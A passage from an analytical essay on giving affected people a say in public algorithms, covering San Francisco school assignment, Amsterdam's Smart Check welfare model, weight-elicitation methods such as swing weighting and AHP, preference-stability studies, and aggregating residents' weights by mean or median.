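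Their interviews are better evidence of how the process felt than of how much segregation the algorithm caused. Assignment by home address also produces segregated schools. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that the San Francisco interviews lacked marginalised families.

The argument has a good reply, much of it from Robertson and Salehi. People can express preferences about a system's parameters, the settings that govern how it works, as well as about its results. Families could say how much closeness to home or a language programme should count, or vote on the order of the priority categories. Such a vote lets a parent separate two preferences that a ranking mixes together. A mother can want her own child at the most popular school and also think that children from under-served areas should get priority there. Families who discuss the settings before they vote may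 also learn what other families need.

In 2014 Matt Kasman, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, showed San Francisco's school district simulations of a proposal to put local children ahead of those from under-served neighbourhoods. The simulations predicted that the proposal would make access to education less equal, which helped persuade policymakers to reject it. Officials were thus able to debate one parameter with a forecast of its effects, but families would need more accessible tools to do the same.

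The reply leaves the choice of parameters open. Robertson and colleagues cite two studies, one on conference volunteers and one on organ transplants, in which researchers asked people which factors should count. For almost every factor, some participants thought it was very important and others felt strongly that it should not count at all. Someone has to settle that dispute before anybody can vote on a weight. The vote would also exclude the Advisory Council's demand, because it concerns where the district spends money and not how it fills seats. Deliberation also takes time, which poorer families already lacked.

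The district's proposed replacement changed the options instead of the arithmetic. Each child would choose among schools within a zone, and the district would draw each zone to reflect the city's mix of incomes, ethnic groups and levels of English proficiency. Families would still rank schools, but the zones would limit how far those rankings could separate children from different groups.

### Amsterdam asks welfare recipients about Smart Check

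In San Francisco, the people affected had no formal way to reject the system. Amsterdam asked for the opinion of a council that represented the people affected there, and the council told the city to stop.

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score. The city expected to investigate fewer people, find more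 errors and save 2.4 million euros a year.

Smart Check flagged applications with a score above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Any such threshold implicitly weighs needless investigations against missed errors. Suppose the score p is the true probability that an application needs investigating. Flagging it is worthwhile if p times the benefit of catching an error exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a needless investigation. A threshold of 0.56 then implies that a needless investigation counts 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.27, times as much as a missed error. Smart Check's true ratio was different because its scores were not accurate probabilities. More than half of its training cases needed investigating, but far fewer real applications did.

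The city also had to decide what it meant by treating groups fairly. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, calculated several measures of fairness for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
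| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the measure in the bottom row, and against everyone else on the other three. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot equalise all these measures at once. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a reasonable value judgment, but the city made it within the project.

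The Participation Council spoke for welfare recipients. The ordinance that created it, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad* (2015), limited it to 15 members and reserved at least a third of the seats for individual clients of the welfare department. The rest were for organisations that represented clients. The city executive had to consider the council's advice expressly but did not have to follow it.

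According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the council gave valuable input on the design. In late 2021 the Smart Check team explained the model's purpose, data, parameters and bias tests to the members, answered their questions and asked for advice. The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary of the advice, members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud and objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when, according to their letter, only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

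The city accepted the criticisms that it could turn into changes to the model. It removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and it took more care over personal data. It did not accept the advice to stop. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it, because members were too emotionally invested in the benefits system and feared another scandal.

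Tests in May 2022 partly supported the council's fears. The model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The team reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others, and the gap nearly disappeared. Amsterdam's official Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, then described the model as more accurate than staff and more even-handed on almost all sensitive characteristics.

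The pilot processed nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that Smart Check led to more investigations, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.

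Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account, in which the model appeared to do better than the old method and raise fewer false alarms, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing because it is based on separate results for each group, which the city calculated at Lighthouse's request. Lighthouse also points out that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison.

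Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city executive responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the elected city council endorsed his decision on 17 April 2024. The Participation Council got the outcome it wanted, two years late and after the city had spent roughly 535,000 euros, but its advice did not decide the matter. Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. Some of the team wanted another year to fix the model. If the pilot had passed its bias tests, the city would probably have continued, even though the objections about proportionality and democratic control would have been just as strong.

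The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, before the final vote. The explanatory note in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. The city created a successor a year later, with six to twelve members appointed by the executive. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) bars former members of the old council from joining. The city explains this as rotation, but the rule also excludes everyone who had learned to question an algorithm on the old council.

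### Who takes part

The Participation Council's members knew the benefits system well but could not stop the project. The city's elected councillors had far more power, but they heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work on it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing councillors rather than asking for their vote. Any way of choosing participants involves a similar trade-off between knowledge, time and authority.

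| Participants | Who turns up | Time for the task | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected councillors | People who win elections | Little for any one system | Voters |
| Representatives of affected groups | Experienced clients and advocates | Regular meetings over several years | Their organisations, if they have one |
| Residents drawn by lot | Those who accept an invitation | A fixed number of sessions | Nobody, formally |
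| Respondents to an open call | Those who hear of it and have time | As much as each can spare | Nobody |

Voters can remove councillors, which gives councillors the best claim to decide for the whole city. But elections also cover housing, policing and taxes, and hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of the threshold in a welfare model. Councillors can do little about an algorithm unless officials tell them about it early and explain which choices are still open.

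Representatives of affected groups bring experience that the others lack. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s. But their mandate is weak. Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 recipients did not elect the council. The city executive appointed its members, whom the council itself had nominated. A German works council, by contrast, is elected by employees and can refuse to approve a table of points. The Participation Council also had to answer a request for advice within four weeks, or eight with an extension, and the city disregarded late advice. Its members received a flat expense allowance.

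A lottery reaches people who would never volunteer for a committee. Openresearch.amsterdam describes the European Commission's citizen panels, which meet both in groups of about 12 and in full sessions, and send recommendations to the Commission. The Swiss city of Winterthur drew a committee by lot for its culture fund. But a lottery across a whole city gives a small group few seats. In Amsterdam, which has more than 900,000 residents, a random panel of 50 would include about two welfare recipients. The organisers could reserve seats for recipients or draw from recipients alone, but then they would be deciding in advance whose view counts most.

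An open call costs the least and tends to attract people who already have a voice. In a small example from California, Robertson and colleagues recruited San Francisco parents through four parenting groups on email and Facebook, and all twelve who gave their education had at least a bachelor's degree. In Oakland, the researchers recruited through community organisations and Twitter, and their interviewees included people who had left education after middle school or had no schooling. These people volunteered to be interviewed rather than to make a decision, but a city that announces a consultation online should expect the same bias.

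Experts can fill some gaps but cannot speak for the people affected. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, an advisory council on algorithms, consists of academic experts under a professor of public innovation. They are well placed to notice that a threshold is too low, but have no special standing to say how many needless investigations are acceptable. Amsterdam's new advisory council on the Participatiewet includes both experts and people affected. An October 2025 amendment, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), opened it to former clients and people with professional experience, with a target of at least six seats for current clients and their organisations.

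### How much say for those affected, and for those who pay

Most people who pay for a public service do not use it. If 2,000 residents ride the city's vans and 98,000 others help to pay for them, giving every resident an equal vote on w gives the passengers 2 per cent of the votes. Yet changing w to switch between the three plans moves waiting time from some passengers to others and, if the plans cost the same, takes nothing from anyone else. The other residents therefore have little reason to vote on w, although they have a strong reason to vote on the budget.

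This suggests that everyone who pays should decide, through an elected body, how much to spend, and that users should decide how to share out the service within that limit. The arrangement has two weaknesses. A tight budget can leave users with only poor plans to choose from, like the San Francisco families who found no suitable school on the list. Users also disagree. If most passengers live in busy districts, they can outvote those in remote ones on every question about how evenly to spread the service, so the minority may need a constraint that the majority cannot remove.

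The division stops working when an objective sets the users' interests directly against the public's money, as happened with Smart Check. The projected saving of 2.4 million euros would have been worth less than three euros a year to each resident of Amsterdam, while an applicant who faces a needless investigation may wait longer for money to live on. Advocates of a larger say for those affected can point to this difference in stakes. But every group that receives public money has more at stake in it than the average taxpayer does, and few people would let each group set its own payments.

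A veto for the affected group would have spared Amsterdam the cost of the pilot. It would also have left the existing process in place, and while testing Smart Check, the city found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the old process discriminatory, but it had no power to change that either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the model meant deciding to return to biased screening.

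A rule could give the Participation Council's objection more force without making it binding. It could require the elected city council to vote, before any development, on a proposal that the affected group opposes. Under such a rule, IJmker and her colleagues would have faced the Participation Council's arguments in 2022, when stopping cost less. Amsterdam's ordinance required only the executive, which was also in charge of the project, to weigh the advice.

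### Values that do not fit on one scale

Some people would object to the weights however fairly a community chose them. They hold that certain values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures them. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for this. Suppose a resident cannot say whether Fast or Even is better. If she thought they were equal, a small improvement to Fast, such as one minute off the average wait, should make her prefer it. If the improvement doesn't help her decide, she did not consider the plans equal. A weighted sum cannot represent her view, because one plan's total must be higher than the other's or equal to it.

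A related objection is that some trade-offs are wrong even when people can calculate them. A person may refuse to say how many euros of recovered benefits would justify an unannounced visit to an innocent applicant's home, because naming a figure treats privacy as something for sale. The Participation Council raised this kind of objection when it argued that the experiment affected fundamental rights. But it also complained that the model was disproportionate, which meant weighing a harm against a benefit, as people who argue from rights often do.

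The usual reply is that every allocation already implies a trade-off. Amsterdam's caseworkers decided how many innocent people to investigate for each error they found, although nobody gave them a number. A city that runs Middle instead of Fast has accepted a longer average wait in exchange for a smaller gap, whether or not anyone discussed it. Writing down the weight lets people see the trade-off and dispute it. This is a strong argument for publishing trade-offs, and refusing to use numbers does not prevent the losses.

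But a sensible choice may not fit any fixed set of weights. The fourth van plan, with an average wait of 31 minutes and a gap of 18, doesn't win under any weights. A city may still have a good reason to choose it, for example that closing a large gap matters more than closing the last few minutes of a small one.

A constraint can express such a judgement, and it also suits people who regard a minimum level of service as a right. But if the city caps the gap at 20 minutes and chooses the fourth plan over Middle, the average passenger waits five minutes longer. Residents who believe the cap protects a right can accept the longer wait without agreeing that five minutes is what the right is worth.

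## Asking people for their weights

After a city has settled its objectives and limits, it still has to ask people for weights, and hardly anybody has a weight for evenness in mind before being asked. Elicitation is any procedure for turning a person's answers or choices into weights, and it can take anywhere from a minute to several sessions. Different procedures often produce different weights for the same person, and in the van service the differences are large enough to change the plan.

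### Ratings, points and swings

The quickest procedure is direct rating. Each resident scores the importance of every objective, say from 0 to 100, and an analyst divides each score by the resident's total. If the city adds cost as a third objective, a resident who gives speed 90, evenness 80 and cost 70 gets weights of about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29. Residents need no training, but they can give every objective 90. Some analysts therefore ask people to divide 100 points among the objectives, so that giving more points to one leaves fewer for the others.

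Both procedures assume that people can judge how important an objective is without knowing how much it could change. Swing weighting includes the amount of change in the question. The analyst describes a van service that is at its worst on both of the city's original objectives, with an average wait of 40 minutes and a gap of 60 minutes between districts. The resident picks the improvement they would want first, either a wait of 20 minutes or no gap. That improvement gets 100 points, and the resident scores the other one against it. A resident who gives 100 points for closing the gap and 50 for cutting the wait has a weight of 0.33 on speed, so Even wins. If an engineer then changes the top of the speed scale from a 20-minute wait to no wait, the improvement in speed doubles, and a resident who wants the same trade-off should give it 100 points too. The drawback is that people have to imagine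 a service nobody would run, and somebody usually has to explain why they are being asked to.

A trade-off question measures the rate of exchange directly. The analyst might ask how large a gap the resident would accept, starting from no gap, to cut the average wait from 40 minutes to 20. An answer of 30 minutes again gives a weight of 0.33 on speed. One set of experiments reviewed in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) found that people often struggle with questions like this.

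The starting number also affects the weights. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) compared five procedures in an internet experiment. One of them, SMART, starts by giving 10 points to the least important objective, while swing weighting starts by giving 100 to the most important. People moved away from the starting number in nearly even steps. With four objectives, someone might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70 under SMART, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 under swing weighting. The order is the same, but the top objective's weight drops from 0.50 to 0.29 and the bottom one's rises from 0.07 to 0.21. Pöyhönen concludes that people's numbers mostly convey a ranking, although the formula treats them as exact ratios.

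### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the US transplant network used in its public exercise on allocating donor lungs, people compare two objectives at a time. They rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Comparing every pair takes three comparisons for three objectives, 15 for six and 45 for ten.

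Suppose a resident judges speed twice as important as evenness, evenness three times as important as cost, and speed six times as important as cost. The analyst enters these answers in a grid and fills the opposite cells with their reciprocals. A common way to get the weights is to take the geometric mean of each row, here the cube root of the product of its three numbers, and divide each mean by the sum of all three means.

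| | Speed | Evenness | Cost | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 0.60 |
| Evenness | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.30 |
| Cost | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

These answers are consistent because 2 × 3 = 6. If the resident had given 2 as the last answer instead of 6, the answers would contradict one another. The geometric means would be 1.59, 1.14 and 0.55, and the weights about 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17. The calculation spreads the contradiction over all three weights, so it can't be seen from the weights alone.

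Analysts therefore check for consistency, usually by comparing the contradictions in a person's answers with those in grids of random answers. By convention, the person should reconsider if the ratio is above 0.1, and here it is about 0.12. The check can detect a conflict but cannot identify the mistaken answer, and the resident could remove the conflict by changing any one of the three.

| Answer the resident changes | Speed | Evenness | Cost |
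|---|---|---|---|
| Speed over cost, from 2 to 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Evenness over cost, from 3 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Speed over evenness, from 2 to 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

In the last row, evenness has more weight than speed, so an analyst who tidies up the answers without checking with the resident may reverse the resident's priorities.

Consistent answers can also be meaningless. A resident who answers 1 to every question passes the check with a perfect score. So can a resident who has never thought about how long the waits are, since the standard AHP question doesn't mention their range. With two objectives there is only one comparison, so there is nothing to check. A careful person's answers can also be inconsistent because of the scale. Someone who thinks speed is four times as important as evenness, and evenness four times as important as cost, needs to answer 16 when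 comparing speed with cost, but the scale stops at 9.

The wording of the answers also causes trouble. Many AHP questionnaires let people choose a phrase, which the software converts into a number. Pöyhönen tried the standard numbers and a "balanced" set that spreads the resulting weights more evenly. "Strongly more important" stood for 5 in the standard set and 2.33 in the balanced one, yet people chose it about equally often, 22 per cent of the time with the standard set and 18 per cent with the balanced one. "Slightly more important" stands for 3 in the standard set and 1.5 in the balanced one. A van passenger who says speed is slightly more important than evenness therefore gives speed a weight of 0.75 and gets the Fast plan with the standard numbers, but gives it 0.60 and gets the Middle plan with the balanced ones.

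### Ranges, lists and the pull towards equal weights

Swing weighting works only if people account for the range the analyst shows them. Psychologists test this by changing the range and checking whether the weights change too. In early experiments by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, college students weighted the attributes of apartments and sites for natural gas plants, and changing the range barely affected their weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured the adjustment on an index from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (as much as theory requires). Monat gives their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

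The procedure makes a large difference. For Fischer's experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Monat lists an index of 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions.

Even a sizeable adjustment may not be enough. In Monat's example, a buyer choosing among three cars puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The cars cost 15,900, 16,000 and 16,100 dollars, and the price scale runs from the highest of these to the lowest, so a difference of 200 dollars covers the whole scale. The most expensive car is best on everything else, but the cheapest wins with 7 points out of 10 against 3. Full adjustment would cut the weight on price to 0.18 and reverse the result. With the partial adjustment typical of swing weighting, the weight falls only to 0.51, and the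 cheapest car still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. According to Monat, Weber and Borcherding (1993), in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*, advised analysts to avoid judgments of importance. Monat thinks this conclusion is unfounded. In Monat's view, people hold general values that they are reluctant to change for each new set of options, so the analyst should leave their weights alone and fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst values the decision-maker can imagine. This suits a single car buyer better than a city, where residents imagine different extremes and somebody would have to set common ends for everyone.

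The weights people give also depend on how analysts divide up the objectives. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, presented as three, four, five or six separate items. An objective got significantly more total weight when it was split into more items. The effect occurred with several procedures, though it was somewhat weaker when analysts inferred the weights from judgments of whole options.

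One explanation is that people start from equal weights for everything on the list and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* tested this on employees of an electric utility, who weighted the environmental and economic effects of ways to expand the power system. The results fitted the explanation, and the employees' weights were closer together than their underlying preferences.

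The two biases can combine to change the order of a resident's recorded priorities. Suppose a resident's true weights are 0.6 for speed, 0.3 for evenness and 0.1 for cost, but every answer lands halfway between the true weight and an equal share. With three items on the list, the city records 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. If an official splits cost into fuel and wages, each with a true weight of 0.05, the equal share drops to 0.25 and the two items get 0.15 each. Cost now has a total of 0.30 and overtakes evenness, which has 0.275, although the resident's true weights haven't changed.

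Pöyhönen objected that the early splitting experiments averaged over groups, and that an average may not match anyone's opinion. In her own data, people gave one objective an average weight of about 0.5 when they weighted it whole and 0.64 when they weighted its four parts. But one of them gave it nearly the same weight both ways, 0.77 and 0.79. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) found that splitting an objective can lower its weight as well as raise it. A city therefore cannot correct the answers by taking a fixed percentage off the weight of every objective it has split.

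### Inferring weights from choices

People can also reveal weights without stating any. An analyst shows them pairs of concrete cases, asks which should come first, and fits a statistical model to the choices. Stakeholders of a food-donation service helped to build an algorithm partly in this way. A common version is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

log(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = β1 × (A1 − B1) + β2 × (A2 − B2) + …

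Each difference is how far apart the two cases are on one feature, and each β is the model's estimated weight for that feature. Suppose one van passenger's estimated weights are −0.12 per minute of average wait and −0.03 per minute of gap. Middle has six more minutes of wait than Fast, which contributes −0.72, and 36 fewer minutes of gap, which contributes 1.08. The total is 0.36, so the passenger would choose Middle about 59 per cent of the time. A minute of wait counts four times as much as a minute of gap, so w is about 0.57 on the city's original scales.

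The analyst can express the result in units of minutes, so nobody has to interpret the word "important". But the procedure needs many answers from each person. It also assumes that the description covers everything that matters to them, that they decide by adding up weighted differences, and that they would choose the same way next week. Studies of kidney allocation have tested the last two assumptions.

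### Whether people choose the same way twice

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, obesity and the hours they could work after the transplant. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a new order.

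On the three easy pairs, the 52 participants in the analysis made their usual choice more than 99 per cent of the time. On the three hard pairs, they went against it 12 to 14 per cent of the time, and only five people made the same choice every time on every pair. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. They also took longer when they went against their usual choice. Reversals were more common when the two patients had similar totals under the participant's own estimated weights.

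Such close calls are also the most informative for estimating a weight. A resident whose weight on speed is 0.30 can easily choose between Fast and Even, but that choice does little to show whether the weight is 0.30 or 0.35. The analyst needs pairs that the resident finds almost equal, the same pairs on which people reverse their choices.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4 per cent for models of two different people. Imperfect fitting explains part of the disagreement between models of the same person, since models of an artificial participant that followed fixed rules agreed on only 88.6 per cent of pairs.

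The samples were small, but a larger study had similar results. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when several features favoured opposite options. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and estimated weights were both unstable than for the 147 whose answers and weights were both stable. In most tests, the error rate for the unstable group rose further over time.

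Some of these changes may deserve respect. The steadier participants came to rely more on the feature they cared about most, which could mean that they had worked out what they thought or that they were tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that an analyst cannot tell these apart from the choices alone, so one who uses the latest answers is judging which answers count. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving may also choose differently each time without having changed their view.

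Participants who finished all five sessions also rated and ranked the features for importance. These ratings differed most from people's choices in the two groups with the steadiest answers. People in these groups relied on very few features when choosing but still rated others as relevant. A direct rating would therefore have overstated how many objectives influenced them.

### Whether people think in weighted sums

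A weighted sum may predict a person's choices without describing how they reached them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public in 2024 and asked them to explain three choices between kidney patients. Some used points. One counted the features in favour of each patient and gave extra credit for dependents and years of life. But ten of the 20 used thresholds or other nonlinear scales. One of them cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not whether there were one or two. Several people considered waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, which the interviewers had given as the average life expectancy on dialysis.

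An analyst can accommodate these habits with a stepped or curved rating scale. A weight that depends on another feature is harder to represent. Two participants counted dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young, so the formula would need an extra term for the combination of dependents and age.

Some rules cannot be expressed as scores. One participant put years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, B would gain 16 and has one, and C would gain 12 and has two. B beats A on dependents, C beats B on dependents, and A beats C on years of life. No set of scores can match all three choices, so a model that gives each patient a total score must get at least one wrong.

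When interviewers showed participants five descriptions of how people decide, many said the one about assigning weights was closest to their own approach. When asked for the weights, they said which features mattered more but gave no exact figures. Several seemed to be describing the policy they would recommend rather than how they had just decided. Four changed their minds about a feature while explaining themselves. One had dismissed working hours, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

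Twenty interviews cannot show how common these habits are, and people's later explanations may be tidier than the thinking behind them. Other evidence favours the formula. In *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, seventy people weighted attributes by several procedures, with money at stake. The procedures produced systematically different weights, but most predicted the participants' choices about equally well, and linear models did better than non-linear ones. Only equal weighting was clearly worse. A weighted sum can therefore summarise most choices adequately but fail where people apply a threshold or an exception. A city can find those cases only by asking people for their reasons, which a questionnaire about weights does not do.

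### Language models as interviewers

Interviews are expensive, and since 2025 researchers have tried using language models to conduct or support them. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to interview people about their experience with a chatbot immediately after they had talked to it. GPT-4o had access to the conversation. The questions were not about weights, but a city could interview passengers the same way about a trip they had just taken.

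*From Weights to Words* (2026) comes closer to elicitation. The study involved 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. The researchers estimated participants' preferences from their choices and used a language model to put the strongest ones into sentences. In one condition, participants could affirm or remove each sentence, so they could reject a weight wrongly assigned to them, which the ordinary choice procedure does not allow. However, people may accept a sentence about their values because it sounds reasonable.

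In *Let Me Clarify* (2026), 32 people used an interactive tool to work out what they value in an essay. The tutorial explained that accepting a proposed attribute meant it mattered to them, not that the tool measured it correctly. City officials would need to draw the same distinction, because a passenger who agrees that speed matters has not approved measuring it with an average that leaves out refused trips. All but one of the 32 used language models daily or regularly, so they poorly represent people who book a van by phone.

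Asking a language model to answer in place of the public would cost less than a survey, but its answers can differ substantially from people's. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) tested several models on choices between hotel rooms and compared the prices implied by their choices with those from a survey of people. When the models had no information about a particular guest, their choices generally implied lower prices for a harbour view and a higher floor than people's did. For another attribute, the implied price was about twice the human figure with Gemini 3.1 Pro and four times with a Llama model. These gaps are too large for simulated answers to replace those of residents, though they may help to test a questionnaire for confusing wording.

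### Matching the method to the group

Trade-off questions suit elected councillors, who have little time but can question an analyst in person. The answers are in minutes, and councillors can defend them to voters. Representatives of affected groups have more time, and they should explain concrete choices aloud before anyone asks them for numbers. Their explanations can reveal a missing objective or a threshold that belongs in a constraint.

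Residents drawn by lot usually have several sessions and a facilitator, which makes swing weighting practical. They can answer once, discuss the results, and answer again at a later session. AHP also works in such a group if the facilitator states the range of each objective and raises any contradictions with the person who gave the answers. Pöyhönen found in small, preliminary tests that people who learned how the method worked showed less bias, and recommended using these methods only with a skilled analyst.

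An open online consultation has no such guide, and it resembles the experiments in which the biases appeared. The safest option there is to have people choose between whole plans, with the waits and gaps written out. A few choices per person are enough to estimate the group's weights but not each individual's. Asking everyone for more would drive people away. Of the 82 people who started Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, only 29 gave all 600 answers. A form that asks for numbers adds a different kind of effort. Robertson and colleagues describe an experiment on dividing up tasks in which people found it hard to put numbers on their preferences and fell back on error-prone shortcuts.

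When people are unsure, the analyst can accept a range. Pöyhönen describes preference programming, in which people give intervals and narrow them only until one option comes out ahead. A resident who says that speed is between 1 and 1.8 times as important as evenness gives speed a weight between 0.50 and 0.64. Middle wins throughout that range on the original scales, so the analyst doesn't need a more exact answer.

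A city can test whether the weights reflect residents' values or the design of its questionnaire. It can randomly assign people to two versions that differ in the starting number, the range of an objective or the level of detail in the list. The weights should change when the range does, but not when only the starting number or the level of detail changes. Nearly equal weights are a warning sign, particularly if they change when an official splits an item. The city can also ask people to repeat a few difficult comparisons a week later and count how many choices reverse, or compare what people say matters with what they choose, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) does for chatbot answers.

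The size of such an effect matters less than whether it changes which plan wins. If one version of the form gives an average weight of 0.45 on speed and the other gives 0.60, the wording has influenced the answers, but Middle wins with both. If the versions give 0.60 and 0.75, they lead to different plans, so whoever chose the form determined which plan won.

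## Combining many people's weights into one set

A questionnaire gives the city hundreds of different sets of weights, but the van service can use only one set at a time. An aggregation rule turns many people's weights or choices into a single decision. Averaging seems so natural that officials may not notice they have chosen a rule, but different rules can produce different plans from the same answers. Some rules also let people benefit from misreporting what they want.

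### How the mean rewards exaggeration

Suppose a committee of five sets the weight on speed by averaging its members' answers. Four members want 0.62 and the fifth wants 0.80. Their honest answers average 0.656, which selects Middle. If the fifth member reports 1.00 instead, the mean rises to 0.696 and Fast wins. She prefers Fast at her true weight of 0.80, so she gains by exaggerating, although the other four prefer Middle. If the other four anticipate this, they can each report 0.525 to bring the mean back to 0.62, but then none of the five is reporting the weight they want.

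*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) describes the same flaw in public budgeting. A voter who wants to split money 60/40 between two projects may ask for 100/0 if the first project has little support. Much of the paper's theory also applies to weights because, like budget shares, they are each zero or more and total 1.

In a consultation of 1,000 residents, one person can move the mean by at most 0.001, but an organised group can move it much further. If honest reports would average 0.64, but 100 residents who want 0.70 all report 1.00, the mean rises to 0.67 and Fast replaces Middle.

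When people are honest, averaging their weights has the advantage of ranking the plans in the same order as adding up all the residents' totals. This is because each resident's total for a plan is a weighted sum. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) calls this kind of adding up utilitarian and describes it as one of the two most popular ways to combine a group's views. Suppose six of ten people want a weight of 0.9 on speed and four want 0.1. The mean is 0.58, which selects Middle. By their own weights, the six score Middle at 0.69 and Fast at 0.90, while the four score Middle at 0.61 and Fast at only 0.10. The comparison assumes that a point means as much to one person as to another, which no questionnaire about weights can establish.

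### The median and its majority

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. The committee's median is 0.62, and it stays there if the fifth member reports 1.00. In general, a person whose answer is above the median can move it only by reporting a number below it, which takes the result further from what they want. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, note that the median also limits any single voter's influence, although someone who registers for an online vote under several names can still shift it.

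In the van service, if the number of voters is odd, the plan selected by the median weight would beat each of the other two in a majority vote. If the median is 0.62, more than half the voters have a weight below 0.667 and so prefer Middle to Fast. More than half also have a weight above 0.364 and so prefer Middle to Even.

That is also its weakness, because a bare majority can get everything it wants. For the ten people split six to four, the median is 0.9, so Fast wins and the four get the plan they like least. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, every family wants the whole school budget to go to its own neighbourhood school. A rule that minimises the total distance from people's proposals, as the median does, would give all the money to the neighbourhood with the most families.

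With three objectives, the median can fail altogether. If three people each put all their weight on a different objective, every objective gets weights of 1, 0 and 0. All three medians are zero, so every plan scores the same.

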